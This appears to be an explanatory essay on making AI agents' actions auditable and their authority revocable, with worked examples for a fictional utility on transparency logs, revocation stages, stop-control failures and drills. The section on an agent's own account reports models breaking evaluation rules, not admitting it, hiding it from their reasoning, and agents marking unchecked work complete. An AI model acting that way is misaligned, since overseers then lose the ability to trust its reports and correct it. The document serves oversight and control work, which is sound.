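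An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree without revealing the other records. For record 3, the proof consists of the values 43 and 15. The examiner hashes the record to get 13, combines 13 with 43 to get 40, and combines 15 with 40 to get the root, 25.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of records adds one level. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 8 entries and a proof of 3 hashes. The fictional company's 730,000 records need 20 levels, since 2¹⁹ is 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A proof therefore contains up to 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

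A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier root. Suppose the examiner saved the root when the toy log had three records. The third record had no partner yet, so that root was 3 × 15 + 7 × 13 = 136, which reduces to 36. To show that the four-record log extends the earlier one, the company supplies 15, 13 and 43. The examiner uses the first two values to rebuild the old root, 36, and all three to rebuild the new one, 25. With a real hash, the company couldn't supply values that produce both roots if it had changed any of the first three records after the examiner saved the old root.

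### Two histories and the witnesses who expose them

These proofs only check a record against the root the examiner was given. Suppose the fictional company tells its regulator that line 3 was open for 30 minutes, to avoid a penalty, and tells its insurer that it was open for 90 minutes, to claim more. It gives the regulator the root 25 and the insurer the root 45. Both receive valid proofs, because each tree is internally consistent. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation.

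Anyone who compares the two roots can prove that the company presented two versions of the log, because it signed both roots for the same log length. A regulator and an insurer have no routine reason to make that comparison, but independent witnesses can do it for everyone. Each witness stores the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof from the company before signing a new one. Readers then accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

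The number of signatures readers require determines how many dishonest witnesses it takes to get two conflicting histories signed. If there are five witnesses and readers require three signatures, two groups of three may share only one witness, so one dishonest witness could be enough. If readers require four, any two groups share at least three witnesses, all of whom would have to cheat. But two witnesses with broken computers would then stop the log from publishing any new root.

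A neighbouring utility or a university could act as a witness without seeing any records, because consistency proofs contain only hashes. For the same reason, a witness's signature is no evidence that the records are true.

### Certificate Transparency and its successors

The web already uses such logs. A certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Google launched Certificate Transparency in response to failures of this kind. It puts certificates in Merkle-tree logs that anyone can search. In 2015 Google used the logs to find a certificate for its domain that it had never requested. A subsidiary of the security company Symantec had issued it.

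Symantec was still able to issue the certificate, but the logs made it visible to Google, which happened to be looking and knew that it was wrong. An institution gets much less from publishing a log if nobody reads it.

Birkholz and colleagues extend the design to signed statements of any kind, in an architecture called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its admission rules, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof. Anyone who knows the service's public key can check the receipt offline. The service has to record its admission rules in the same log and apply the latest recorded version, so it can't change them secretly.

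The architecture became a proposed IETF standard in June 2026. According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, a list of the working group's documents, the remaining parts were unfinished in late November. The specification for communicating with a transparency service was with the editors, and the IETF's steering group was due to consider one format for receipts on 17 December. The page also listed more than a dozen drafts on recording what AI agents do, all from individuals and none adopted by the group. The fictional company could reasonably build on the architecture now, but it should expect to replace whichever format it chooses for agents' actions.

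### What to commit to, and when

A commitment made after an incident protects whatever version of events the company has settled on by then. The fictional company therefore needs commitments at three points. For the request to open line 15, they might be:

| Time | Entry in the log | Signed by | Later change it would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00, before any action | The warrant and the version of the switching policy | The network office | A warrant widened, or a policy loosened, to cover what happened |
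| 09:41:30, at the decision | The request, the attestations and the result, with hashes of the warrant and policy | The gateway | A refusal rewritten as an approval |
| 09:41:32 and 10:25 | Line 15 measured as open, then as closed | The line's controller | A long outage shortened |

The gateway should wait for a receipt before it releases the command, so that a crash can't leave line 15 open with no record of the decision.

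A command's effect needs its own log entry because commands can fail. Khan and Kumar K S found that 40 of the 3,548 file changes that coding agents requested never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would have shown all 40 as done.

The company must also decide how often to deposit a root. Until it deposits the next root, an insider can rewrite the records added since the last one without leaving a trace. Daily deposits leave up to 2,000 records exposed at a time, while hourly deposits reduce that to about 83 on average.

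A deposit date shows only the latest time a record could have been written. An entry written at 11:00 can still be dated 09:41, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that the order of statements in a log may differ from the order in which they were issued. The gateway can narrow the range of possible times by copying the latest witnessed root into each decision. Nobody could have known that root before it existed, so the decision can't be older than the root.

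### Outputs and ancestry across organisations

The fictional company's records are less useful when another organisation does part of the work. Suppose the company's planning agent asks a contractor's agent for a repair schedule, and the schedule wrongly lists a live line as switched off. An investigator would have to establish which organisation released this exact schedule and whether the company authorised the contractor's agent to do the work, two questions that Liu and Yu (2026) identify in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*.

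A signed output record shows which schedule the contractor released. The program that runs the contractor's agent hashes the schedule as it goes out and signs the hash, together with the time, an expiry date and a reference to the request. The agent never holds the signing key, so an attacker who misleads the agent can't make it sign a different record. The attacker may still get the agent to write a bad schedule, and the record will then accurately show that the contractor released it.

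Ancestry records address the second question by linking each piece of delegated work to the work that led to it. In the simplest version, the contractor signs a record that includes a hash of the company's record. Liu and Yu point out that a thief who steals the contractor's key can create a record that names any record he can see as its parent, without the company's approval. Replacing the chain with a Merkle tree doesn't help, because the thief can recalculate the root as well.

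Their solution is for both organisations to sign the link. Each signs the same data: a hash of the parent's record and the whole of the child's record except the signatures. A thief with only the contractor's key can't produce the company's signature. Each record also states how many steps it is from the start, so that nobody can present a shortened chain as complete.

Liu and Yu ran 30 tasks in which one agent found another, delegated work to it and received text from a language model. The services all ran on one computer and only stood in for separate organisations. Double signatures raised the average time from 771 to 813 milliseconds, and the evidence took up about 2 kilobytes. The checking software accepted every valid chain. In a separate test, it rejected all 27,000 chains that Liu and Yu had deliberately damaged. This is good evidence that they wrote the software correctly, but it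 doesn't measure how the software would fare against inventive attackers.

With double signatures, the contractor's agent can't start the job if the company's signing computer is down. They also give no protection if both organisations collude, or if one of them rewrites its records of steps that took place entirely on its own systems.

### Entries that nobody made

A Merkle tree can't reveal an action that the company never logged, and Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers may register some of their statements and withhold others.

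Certificate Transparency reduces omissions because browsers such as Chrome and Safari generally reject a public certificate without evidence that a log has accepted it, which gives certificate authorities a reason to use the logs. The fictional company could similarly set its line controllers to refuse any command that arrives without a receipt from the log. This would block unlogged commands only on routes where something checks for a receipt, and a log failure would also stop legitimate switching. To keep switching possible when a storm cuts the connection, the company might let a substation's gateway issue temporary receipts from a local log and register them when the connection returns.

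Serial numbers help an examiner find decisions missing from a gateway's log. If the numbers skip from 40,211 to 40,213, the examiner can ask for 40,212. But an action that bypassed the gateway never received a number, so the company still has to reconcile its log with outside records.

Suppose the company's log for the quarter contains 180,000 actions, while the equipment that carried them out (the line controllers, the bank's payment system and the live software servers) recorded 180,009 changes. Because errors can offset each other in the totals, the company matches the two sets item by item. The result might be:

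| Result of matching | Number |
|---|---|
| Logged actions with a recorded change | 179,982 |
| **Logged actions with no recorded change** | **18** |
| Commands that failed | 12 |
| Changes that took effect after the quarter ended | 6 |
| **Recorded changes with no logged action** | **27** |
| Work that staff did by hand | 11 |
| Actions logged just before the quarter began | 6 |
| Changes that a faulty sensor counted twice | 7 |
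| Unexplained | 3 |

The company set itself a limit of zero unexplained differences, so with three in 180,009 it fails its record claim for the quarter. That rate, about one in 60,000, would be excellent for most clerical work, but it is too high here because a person who bypasses the gateway on purpose may need to do so only once.

The comparison is meaningful only if both sides deposited their roots before either saw the other's records. Otherwise, someone could add 27 entries to the log and produce a perfect match. Someone can still add entries after the roots are deposited, but those entries will be identifiable as late.

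Each explanation also needs its own evidence. "Staff did it by hand" could account for any number of missing entries, so the examiner should accept it only for the 11 changes with a work order that predates the comparison.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

An engineer trying to explain the last three changes might ask the agents whether they made them. The engineer could use their answers to decide where to look, but shouldn't treat them as conclusive.

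In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models had to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system while staying within set rules. Every model broke the rules at least some of the time. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, and AISI doesn't assume they meant to deceive, but an examiner's file would contain the same false statement either way.

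Chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce as they work, was not a reliable substitute. Models often broke a rule without mentioning it in their reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would count as cheating and then went ahead.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, there would be fewer violations to report, but a model might still not be candid about the ones that remain.

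AI systems are also becoming harder for outsiders to check. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the research behind that report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the decline was faster than they had expected. An institution that relies on readable reasoning for its evidence may find that the evidence gets worse each time its supplier upgrades the model.

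Agents' reports can also be unsupported in ordinary work where nobody suspects cheating. Khan and Kumar K S examined 45 of their own sessions with coding agents. Of 322 tasks that the agents marked complete after editing files, 186 (58%) had no test or other check in between. Some of that work may have been good, but marking it complete was not evidence that it was.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, explains why reading such a report more carefully doesn't solve the problem. Two agents can write the same sentence, saying that they kept the newer of two conflicting versions of a file, when one may be giving a true account and the other writing whatever will avoid further questions. Lumbroso's remedy is for the agent to give a reason that would have led to a different choice if the facts had been different. For example, if the agent writes "The older version still used a connection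 that we removed", a reviewer can open the older version and check. An agent can invent a reason of this kind too, but the check can show that it is false.

The fictional company could require the same of its switching agent. An examiner can check "I opened line 15 because its current was above 400 amps at 09:38" against the meter, but has no way to test "I opened line 15 for safety." The company should log the explanation before the outcome is known, label it as the agent's claim, and never count it as a match in the reconciliation.

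### Keeping secrets and deleting records

An append-only log is a bad place for anything the company might have to remove. Khan and Kumar K S studied 45 sessions and found text that looked like a password or access key in 1,326 raw records from 16 of them. Their own ledger filters entries before storing them and keeps no file contents. It took up a fifth as much space as the raw records.

SCITT also allows an issuer to register a hash in place of the statement. The fictional company could then keep its full records in an ordinary database and put only their hashes in the log. Outsiders could still learn something from the number and timing of the entries, since a burst at three in the morning suggests an emergency. The company could make this pattern harder to see by registering entries in batches at fixed times, but then each record would stay unprotected for longer.

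Storing the records separately also makes deletion possible. EU data-protection law, for example, gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. If a customer's medical details appear in a switching record, the company can delete the record and its random value. The commitment stays in the tree, so every other proof still works, but without the random value nobody can test guesses against it. The company's lawyers would have to judge whether the remaining commitment still counts as personal data, particularly if another file links it to the customer.

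Deletion also destroys evidence, and a company with something to hide could use privacy as a pretext for it. A company should therefore commit to its retention schedule in advance and log each deletion, with the rule that required it and the person who approved it. An examiner can then see, for example, that the company deleted 40 records on schedule and one two years early. Where the law allows, the company should keep any record under investigation until the investigation ends.

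The company often needs to disclose only part of a record. It can give each field its own random value and make the fields the bottom row of a small Merkle tree, whose root goes into the main log. To reveal one field of an eight-field record, the company can disclose that field, its random value and three hashes. A customer who lost power could check the time, the purpose and the responsible office without seeing the warrant's limits or the names of other customers.

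The company would prefer to reveal the fields that make it look good. If it shows the regulator that an engineer approved the outage but withholds the time of her approval, every proof will verify, but the regulator won't know whether she approved it before or after the line opened. Before any incident occurs, the examiner should decide which fields each audience receives.

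## Withdrawing authority and proving that it is gone

The fictional company tells its examiner that it can withdraw any agent's authority within 60 seconds, and that nothing takes effect under the old warrant after that. A clerk can quickly mark a warrant as withdrawn in the company's register, but a gateway will keep accepting the warrant until it receives the update.

### One revocation in six stages

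*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. Suppose the fictional company withdraws a storm warrant at 10:00 and sends the revocation through two regional servers, each responsible for four of the eight gateways.

| Stage | What has happened | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **C0**, issuer committed | The issuer has recorded the revocation | 10:00:00: the network office marks the warrant as withdrawn |
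| **C1**, queued | The sender has stored a signed message for delivery | 10:00:01: the message is in the outgoing queue |
| **C2**, transport acknowledged | The receiver has replied that the message arrived | 10:00:02: both regional servers reply |
| **C3**, persisted | The receiver has checked the message and saved it | 10:00:03: both servers have a saved copy |
| **C4**, gateway enforced | Every gateway has switched to refusing the warrant and returned a receipt | 10:00:09: the company holds 8 receipts |
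| **C5**, effect prevented | No effect has occurred under the warrant during a set period | 10:01 to 11:00: the bank, equipment and server records show none |

The revocation is complete for an observation period W only if

C0 ∧ (C4 at every gateway) ∧ (C5 at every gateway throughout W).

The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they only track the message's progress. The evidence for C5 has to come from a record kept where effects occur, such as the bank's statement, because a gateway that wrongly let a payment through may also wrongly record it as refused. Even then, the verdict covers only the listed gateways and calls during the chosen period.

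A system that reports success at C2 or C3 can be wrong, however carefully it keeps its delivery receipts. Liu and colleagues prove this by comparing two cases. In each, the network office records the withdrawal, and both servers acknowledge and save the message. In the first, all 8 gateways refuse the warrant. In the second, one server can't reach one of its gateways, and an agent opens a line through that gateway. The evidence up to C3 is identical, so no rule that uses only this evidence can be right in both cases, as in Zhao's proof about logs. To tell the cases apart, the company needs evidence from the gateways and from the effects, or gateways that stop by themselves when they lose contact.

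### What happened on 16 servers

Liu and colleagues built the second case on 16 cloud servers, 8 of which were gateways. In each round they revoked an authorisation and then attempted 225 calls, each of which would create a file or a database row if it got through. Receiver A was responsible for the gateways that handled 113 of the calls, and receiver B for those that handled the other 112. A network rule then blocked only the connection between receiver B and its four gateways.

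Receiver B acknowledged the revocation and saved it, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. All 112 calls through receiver B's gateways still took effect, while receiver A's gateways refused all 113 of theirs. The researchers ran 30 rounds, then built a second set of 16 servers and ran 30 more, with identical results. No call took effect without the fault or after they repaired it, so it is unlikely that anything other than the blocked connection caused the difference.

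The researchers chose in advance which gateways to cut off, and those gateways happened to handle 112 of the 225 calls, so the 49.8% of calls that got through isn't a failure rate. The experiment shows what follows from such a fault but doesn't measure how often one occurs. It also used only one cloud region, one identity product and one kind of fault.

The calls in those rounds came from a fixed list, so the researchers also tested a live agent, built by others and running on the model gpt-4.1-mini. They gave it ten file and database tasks and revoked its authority just after its first call. In 20 runs where the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls. The gateways refused them all, and no files or databases changed. In 20 runs where the revocation stopped at the receivers, the agent made 344 more calls. All of them went through, causing 145 changes to files or databases.

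These numbers don't give a ratio of harm, because the agent chose each step after seeing whether the last one had worked. The agent was also weak. It completed the task in only 4 of 60 runs, though nobody revoked anything in 20 of those 60. Still, the test shows that an agent doing its ordinary work will use stale authority without intending to evade a stop.

Receipts from every gateway are better evidence than delivery receipts, but they aren't enough either. In eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation, a rule that accepted C3 as completion was wrong seven times. A rule that accepted C4 was wrong five times: three times because effects had occurred, once because evidence about effects was missing, and once because the observation period was still open. The full rule was correct in all eight cases. Since Liu and colleagues wrote both the rule and the cases, this result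 is mainly a check on the rule's logic.

A second delivery channel may help less than expected, because the sender normally removes a message from the queue once a receiver acknowledges it, and a receiver that later checks for pending messages won't find it. The fictional company should keep each revocation pending until all 8 gateways have returned receipts, and resend it to any gateway that hasn't.

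### What a stop button promises

Authority can also outlast a stop command on a single computer. *Stop Means Stop* tested six agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents. It identified four promises that an operator would reasonably infer from the names and documentation of the frameworks' stop controls, although no framework formally guarantees them.

| Promise | Frameworks that broke it | Frameworks that kept it |
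|---|---|---|
| Nothing that needs approval happens while a person is deciding | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | None |
| A rejected action never happens | The same five | None |
| Resuming after a pause doesn't repeat completed actions | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| Nothing takes effect after a cancellation or timeout | All six, in at least one set-up | None |

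The sixth framework, CrewAI, asks for a person's review only after a tool has run, so the first two promises don't apply to it.

The first promise fails when an agent plans two actions in the same step and one of them pauses for approval. The framework suspends that action but continues with the other, which can take effect while the person is still reading the request. In one demonstration, the second action reached an outside service about half a second before the rejection. Deciding faster didn't prevent this, as the action went ahead in every trial whether the pause lasted no time at all or two seconds. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead, but none of the 694 that came later or depended on the approval did.

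Whether cancellation works depends on how a tool is written and run, which an operator can't see. Three of the Python frameworks stopped cleanly when a tool was written to be interruptible. When the same tool ran on a separate thread, the operator received confirmation of the cancellation, but the action still took effect afterwards. The OpenAI kit avoids a related problem by not allowing time limits on tools it can't interrupt.

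To test whether real models trigger the first failure, *Stop Means Stop* ran four of them through LangGraph, 300 times each. An action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs (18%): 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with DeepSeek. This happened whenever a model planned the two actions together, so the rate depended entirely on how the model planned. The three tasks had already provoked such plans, so the 18% is not an estimate for everyday use. In ordinary customer-service tasks from an independent benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly took consequential actions one at a time. But an institution would be relying on the model to keep planning that way, which may change with the next version.

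The repair is to place a gate outside the framework and route every action through it. The gate holds an action until a person decides, refuses it permanently after a rejection, and releases each identified action only once. After a cancellation, it refuses all further requests from that run, including those from a thread that is still running. With the gate in place, none of the 1,200 runs leaked, but this result depends on complete mediation, meaning that no action can bypass the gate.

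The tests also used only one gate, which received each cancellation directly. The fictional company has 8 gates, so it would need both repairs: gates that enforce a stop, and evidence that every gate has received it.

### Which delegated grants fall

When the fictional company withdraws one grant, it has to work out which agents further down should lose their authority. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) describes two ways to get this wrong.

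Suppose the storm coordinator and the maintenance office have both authorised a planning agent, which directs a switching agent. If the company withdraws the coordinator's grant, a simple cascade would cut off both agents and stop legitimate work that the maintenance office's grant still covers. This is called over-revocation.

The opposite error, under-revocation, is more dangerous. Suppose the company has authorised a contractor's agent, which has passed part of the job to an agent at a third firm. If the company searches only its own register and the contractor's, it will miss the third firm's agent, which then keeps authority that nobody intends it to have.

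The correct set of agents to cut off is

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

where G is the network of grants, e is the withdrawn grant, and "reach" means every agent connected by an unbroken path of valid grants to a trusted source. The backslash means "except for". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it used the withdrawn grant. In the first example, the planner and the switching agent can both still be reached through the maintenance office, so the set is empty.

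Simultaneous withdrawals need a single calculation. If the company withdraws both grants to the planner but assesses each separately, it will find each time that the other grant keeps the planner authorised. It would then cut off nobody, even though no valid path is left. To get the right answer, the company must remove both grants from the network before calculating who is still authorised.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, repeating each 20 times. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent was shared, meaning it had more than one source of authority. In all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have cut off a shared agent that still had a valid path, the rule preserved the agent's authority. The tests show that shared agents arise readily in such software, but they did not measure how often institutions withdraw grants that affect those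 agents.

The rule works only when any one valid path is enough. If a switching job needs authority from both the network office and the safety office, losing either authorization should stop the job, so the company would need a different calculation.

Withdrawing authority is simpler when each warrant has a single parent. The company can withdraw the storm warrant and everything derived from it without affecting the planner's maintenance warrant. The planner then keeps only what the maintenance warrant permits, so it may no longer open lines that only the storm warrant covered. Disabling the planner's key would end both warrants, which is right if an attacker has stolen the key but excessive if the storm has passed.

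### Work already in progress

Cutting off every agent doesn't necessarily stop the work they have started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has queued a job and made a reservation with an outside provider. Even after the controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the agent's credential and sees its program exit, the queued job can still turn the reservation into a real effect.

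They call the condition the controller wants *quiescence*: the withdrawn authority has no path left to a new effect. Other work may continue, and effects that a provider has already accepted may still be completed. Reaching quiescence takes several steps:

1. The institution records the withdrawal, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under the old grant.
2. Each place where effects occur, such as the bank or a line controller, installs a fence. After the fence, it accepts nothing under the old authority.
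3. Each system lists everything that could still carry the old authority, including queued jobs, timers, delegated credentials, reservations and automatic retries.
4. The institution accounts for every item on the lists. It may have ended, it may have led to an effect accepted before the fence, or someone may have moved it to another valid grant.

Some actions will reach a provider after the withdrawal but before the provider installs its fence. The fictional company's log and the bank's use separate sequence numbers and clocks, so comparing them can't show which event came first. Zhu and Wang use the bank's own order of events instead. If the bank accepted a payment before installing its fence, it must supply a receipt showing this, and the payment counts as a known past effect. If the bank accepted the payment afterwards, the withdrawal failed.

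Every system can look idle while messages are still in transit between them. The planning agent's server might accurately report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a job, and the contractor's server might accurately report an empty incoming queue just before the job arrives. Zhu and Wang therefore give every handover a unique identifier and match each sent job with exactly one outcome: accepted, refused at a fence, or expired.

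Work that has another source of authority can continue. If the planner has begun an inspection under the storm warrant and its maintenance warrant also covers that inspection, the company can transfer the job to the maintenance warrant. It has to make a new authorisation decision and keep the operation unchanged, or the transfer could be used to add work.

In a small simulated test by Zhu and Wang, the late effect went through in two runs that used only cancellation and in one that only recorded the withdrawal. Fences blocked it in the other four runs, including one with a restart and one with an outdated process still active. The test involved no real providers, which may be less cooperative. If a supplier offers no way to query, fence or expire its scheduled work, the result stays "indeterminate" however long the company waits. The company should find out what a supplier can confirm before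 letting an agent schedule work there.

### Revocation messages and leases

A revocation message takes effect quickly, but only at gateways that receive it. A lease also withdraws authority from a gateway that has lost its connection, because the lease expires when the gateway receives no renewal.

Suppose one of the fictional company's gateways loses contact with the network office while its agents can still reach it. The gateway carries 250 actions a day, and the company has just withdrawn the authority for all of them. If that authority was a 24-hour grant issued moments earlier, the expected number of unauthorised actions is 250. With a 15-minute lease it is

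250 × 15 / 1,440 = 2.6.

If the withdrawal instead comes at a random point in the term, the averages are half as large, at 125 and 1.3.

Shorter leases cause more wrongful stoppages. Suppose the renewal server fails for two hours while every warrant is legitimate. With 15-minute leases renewed at expiry, each gateway has 7.5 minutes left on average and then stops for the remaining 112.5 minutes. With 24-hour grants, each gateway has only a one-in-twelve chance of needing renewal during the failure, and if it does, it stops for an hour on average.

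| | 24-hour grant | 15-minute lease |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions at one unreachable gateway, full term remaining | 250 | 2.6 |
| Unauthorised actions, withdrawal at a random moment | 125 | 1.3 |
| Legitimate actions stopped across all 8 gateways by a two-hour renewal failure | 7 | 156 |

Renewing early prevents many of these stoppages. If the gateways renew a 15-minute lease every 5 minutes, a renewal failure shorter than 10 minutes does not cause a stoppage.

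The balance between the two risks depends on the work. Wrongly stopping a payment usually delays it, but wrongly stopping a switching operation in a storm could leave a street without power until staff take over. The company could therefore use short leases for payments and longer ones for a few narrowly limited storm jobs.

The calculation also assumes that agents act at their average rate, so a lease, like the 60-second limit, needs a cap on the rate of actions. The gateway needs a reliable clock too. If the clock loses 10 minutes over the life of a lease, the gateway will allow about 1.7 more actions, and anyone who can set the clock back can keep the warrant valid indefinitely.

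A 15-minute lease doesn't satisfy the company's 60-second claim when a gateway is unreachable. The company could use leases shorter than a minute, but then even a brief renewal failure would halt the agents. Stating two limits would be more honest: 60 seconds for gateways the company can reach and 15 minutes for those it can't.

Messages can be made more reliable too. Liu, Yu and Zhang simulated 1,000 gateways while the operator suppressed 20% of the revocations. A design that sent messages and repaired missed ones over an independent path let through 0.9 stale calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for gateways that periodically checked a log. When the operator suppressed half, the repair design still let through few stale calls but exceeded the message limit the researchers had set beforehand. An institution can sensibly use messages for speed and leases for the gateways that messages never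 reach.

### Outsiders who haven't heard

A company that withdraws an agent's authority internally may still have obligations to third parties. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that under common law, revocation ends an agent's actual authority but not necessarily its apparent authority. If the company has presented the agent as authorised, it can remain bound to a third party who deals with the agent in good faith and without notice of the revocation.

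An English court applied this rule in *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A man had presented someone to a trader as entitled to act for him. When the man became insane, that person's actual authority ended, but the man was still bound to the trader, who didn't know about the insanity. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense, so the argument for applying the rule to one rests on how the company presented the software to others.

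Suppose the fictional company's purchasing agent has ordered poles from the same supplier for months. The company withdraws the agent's warrant at 10:00, a disconnected gateway lets through another order at 10:10, and the supplier learns of the withdrawal at noon. The supplier may be able to hold the company to the order, even though the company can prove that the warrant had ended. The company needs to notify the agent's regular counterparties as well as its own gateways, and to keep evidence of when each received the notice.

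Blycha and colleagues propose sending each revocation directly to the counterparties' checkpoints, which would then refuse the agent. They also suggest recording separately when authority ended in law and when the agent stopped, so everyone can see how long the exposure lasted. A contract can specify that a revocation entered in a shared register counts as notice, and can divide any loss during the exposure. For people outside the contract, a register entry's effect would depend on legislation.

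### OpenAI's 35 seconds

According to OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026), a central system halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system is connected to every OpenAI research workload that runs a model. If it goes down, model output also stops. This has the same advantage as a lease, because losing contact leads to a stop.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to halt, which itself takes time. TechSpot reported in August 2026 that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could dismiss a possible breach within another 30. If each step took its full time, an hour would pass before the halt order, and the 35 seconds would be about 1% of the total. The 35 seconds also apply to research workloads. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats public release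 as a separate stage with its own safeguards, so a customer can't assume that the same time applies to a model in the customer's own systems.

An outside examiner could confirm the figure with unannounced drills, choosing the moment and the job and recording the time of the order on a clock that OpenAI doesn't control. The time the job stopped should be measured at the network or at the services that receive its output, because a halted job and one that has only stopped reporting can look the same from the control system.

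The examiner would also need a complete list of workloads, since a job missing from the system might never stop. An independent measure, such as the number of chips in use, could reveal missing jobs. To test the automatic stop, the examiner could ask staff to switch off the control system, then check whether output ends everywhere.

If 20 random drills all finish within 35 seconds, the examiner can be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of stops would take longer. Lowering that bound to 5% takes 59 drills, all finishing within 35 seconds. Halting the model's output also may not prevent further effects, because a command it sent a second earlier may still be running somewhere else.

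### A revocation drill

The fictional company has promised one unannounced drill for each of its 20 agents. Each drill needs actions that are real enough to leave outside evidence but do no harm, such as a one-cent payment to the company's own account, a switch on a spare line that serves nobody, or a marked file on a live server. A drill could run as follows:

1. The company and the examiner list the warrant, every warrant derived from it, the 8 gateways, the test actions and the observation period. They deposit an evidence commitment to the list and to the rules for the verdict.
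2. The examiner picks a time at random and tells only the person who will order the withdrawal. In some drills the examiner also cuts one gateway's connection.
3. The agent carries out each test action successfully. Otherwise, a later refusal might mean only that the action never worked.
4. The agent queues one action for later and delegates another, so that the drill covers work in progress.
5. The named employee withdraws the warrant, and the examiner notes the time.
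6. From 60 seconds later until the period ends, the drill attempts the test actions through every gateway, under the original warrant and each derived one.
7. The examiner collects the gateways' receipts and compares them with records from the bank, the equipment and the servers.
8. The examiner checks that agents with other valid warrants kept working. The company then issues a new warrant and confirms that the agent works again.

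The monitor that Liu, Yu and Zhang built returns one of four verdicts, which suit the company's drills:

| Verdict | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete** | Every gateway returned a receipt, every test action has a recorded outcome, the period has ended, and no gateway allowed anything | 8 receipts in 40 seconds, and no effects in the bank, equipment or server records |
| **Partial** | At least one gateway hasn't confirmed that it is refusing the warrant, but nobody has seen it allow anything | 7 receipts, and silence from a substation |
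| **Indeterminate** | Every gateway returned a receipt, but evidence about effects is missing or the period is still open | 8 receipts, but the bank's records for that hour aren't available |
| **Violated** | A gateway allowed an action, or an effect occurred | The one-cent payment arrives 75 seconds after the withdrawal |

A violation takes priority over the other verdicts, and later evidence can't erase it. If the eighth gateway sends its receipt at 10:20, the company knows the gateway now refuses the warrant, but a payment that went through at 10:05 still violated the claim.

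Only a "complete" result counts as a pass. If 17 of the 20 drills are complete, two are partial and one is indeterminate, the company has not met its claim for the quarter, even though nobody saw an unauthorised effect. The company should repair the gateways' connections to address the two partial results. For the indeterminate result, it should first ask the bank for the missing records, which may show that a payment went through.

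## Showing that the institution can run without the system

The fictional company's revocation drills use one-cent payments and a spare line, so nobody suffers when the agent stops. A real revocation would stop work that people depend on. If the agent restores power after storms and nobody else at the company can do it quickly, a manager who suspects the agent is faulty has to choose between relying on an agent she doesn't trust and leaving a town without power. She may leave it running even though the stop control works.

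An institution has the formal power to revoke a warrant if it has the right to withdraw it and a mechanism for doing so. It has the practical power only if it can also bear the consequences until it has repaired or replaced the agent. Timed drills are evidence only of the formal power.

Many institutions may not have even that. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) covers a survey by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software to banks and so has an interest in the result.

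The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of banks and other financial firms, treats the two powers separately. One paragraph requires firms to be able to terminate a technology contract in certain circumstances, such as a serious breach by the supplier. The next requires them to be able to leave contracts for services that support critical functions without disrupting their business, failing to comply with other rules or harming the service to clients.

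### What practical revocability needs

The fictional company needs six things before it can run without its agents. For each one, an examiner could ask for strong evidence and should be wary of a weaker substitute.

| Need | Evidence to ask for | Weaker substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained staff** | People on today's shift complete a sample of jobs while the examiner times them | Certificates from an old course |
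| **Manual procedures** | Someone who didn't write the instructions completes a job from them | A manual stored on the system that would be off |
| **Spare capacity** | Rosters, a count of spare parts, and signed agreements with neighbouring utilities | The total number of employees |
| **Usable data** | Staff open last night's records without the agent or its supplier's software | A contract that promises to return the data |
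| **Alternative suppliers** | A recent trial job with another supplier, and an estimate of the time to switch | A list of names |
| **Safe state for equipment** | Engineers cut the control signal to sample equipment and record what it does | The manufacturer's specification |

A safe state is a condition that equipment can stay in without further commands and without endangering anyone. Choosing one is easy for most payments, because the company can hold them for a day, but harder for power lines. Disconnecting a line may cut off someone's ventilator, while leaving a damaged line live may start a fire, so engineers have to choose the safe state for each line and situation in advance.

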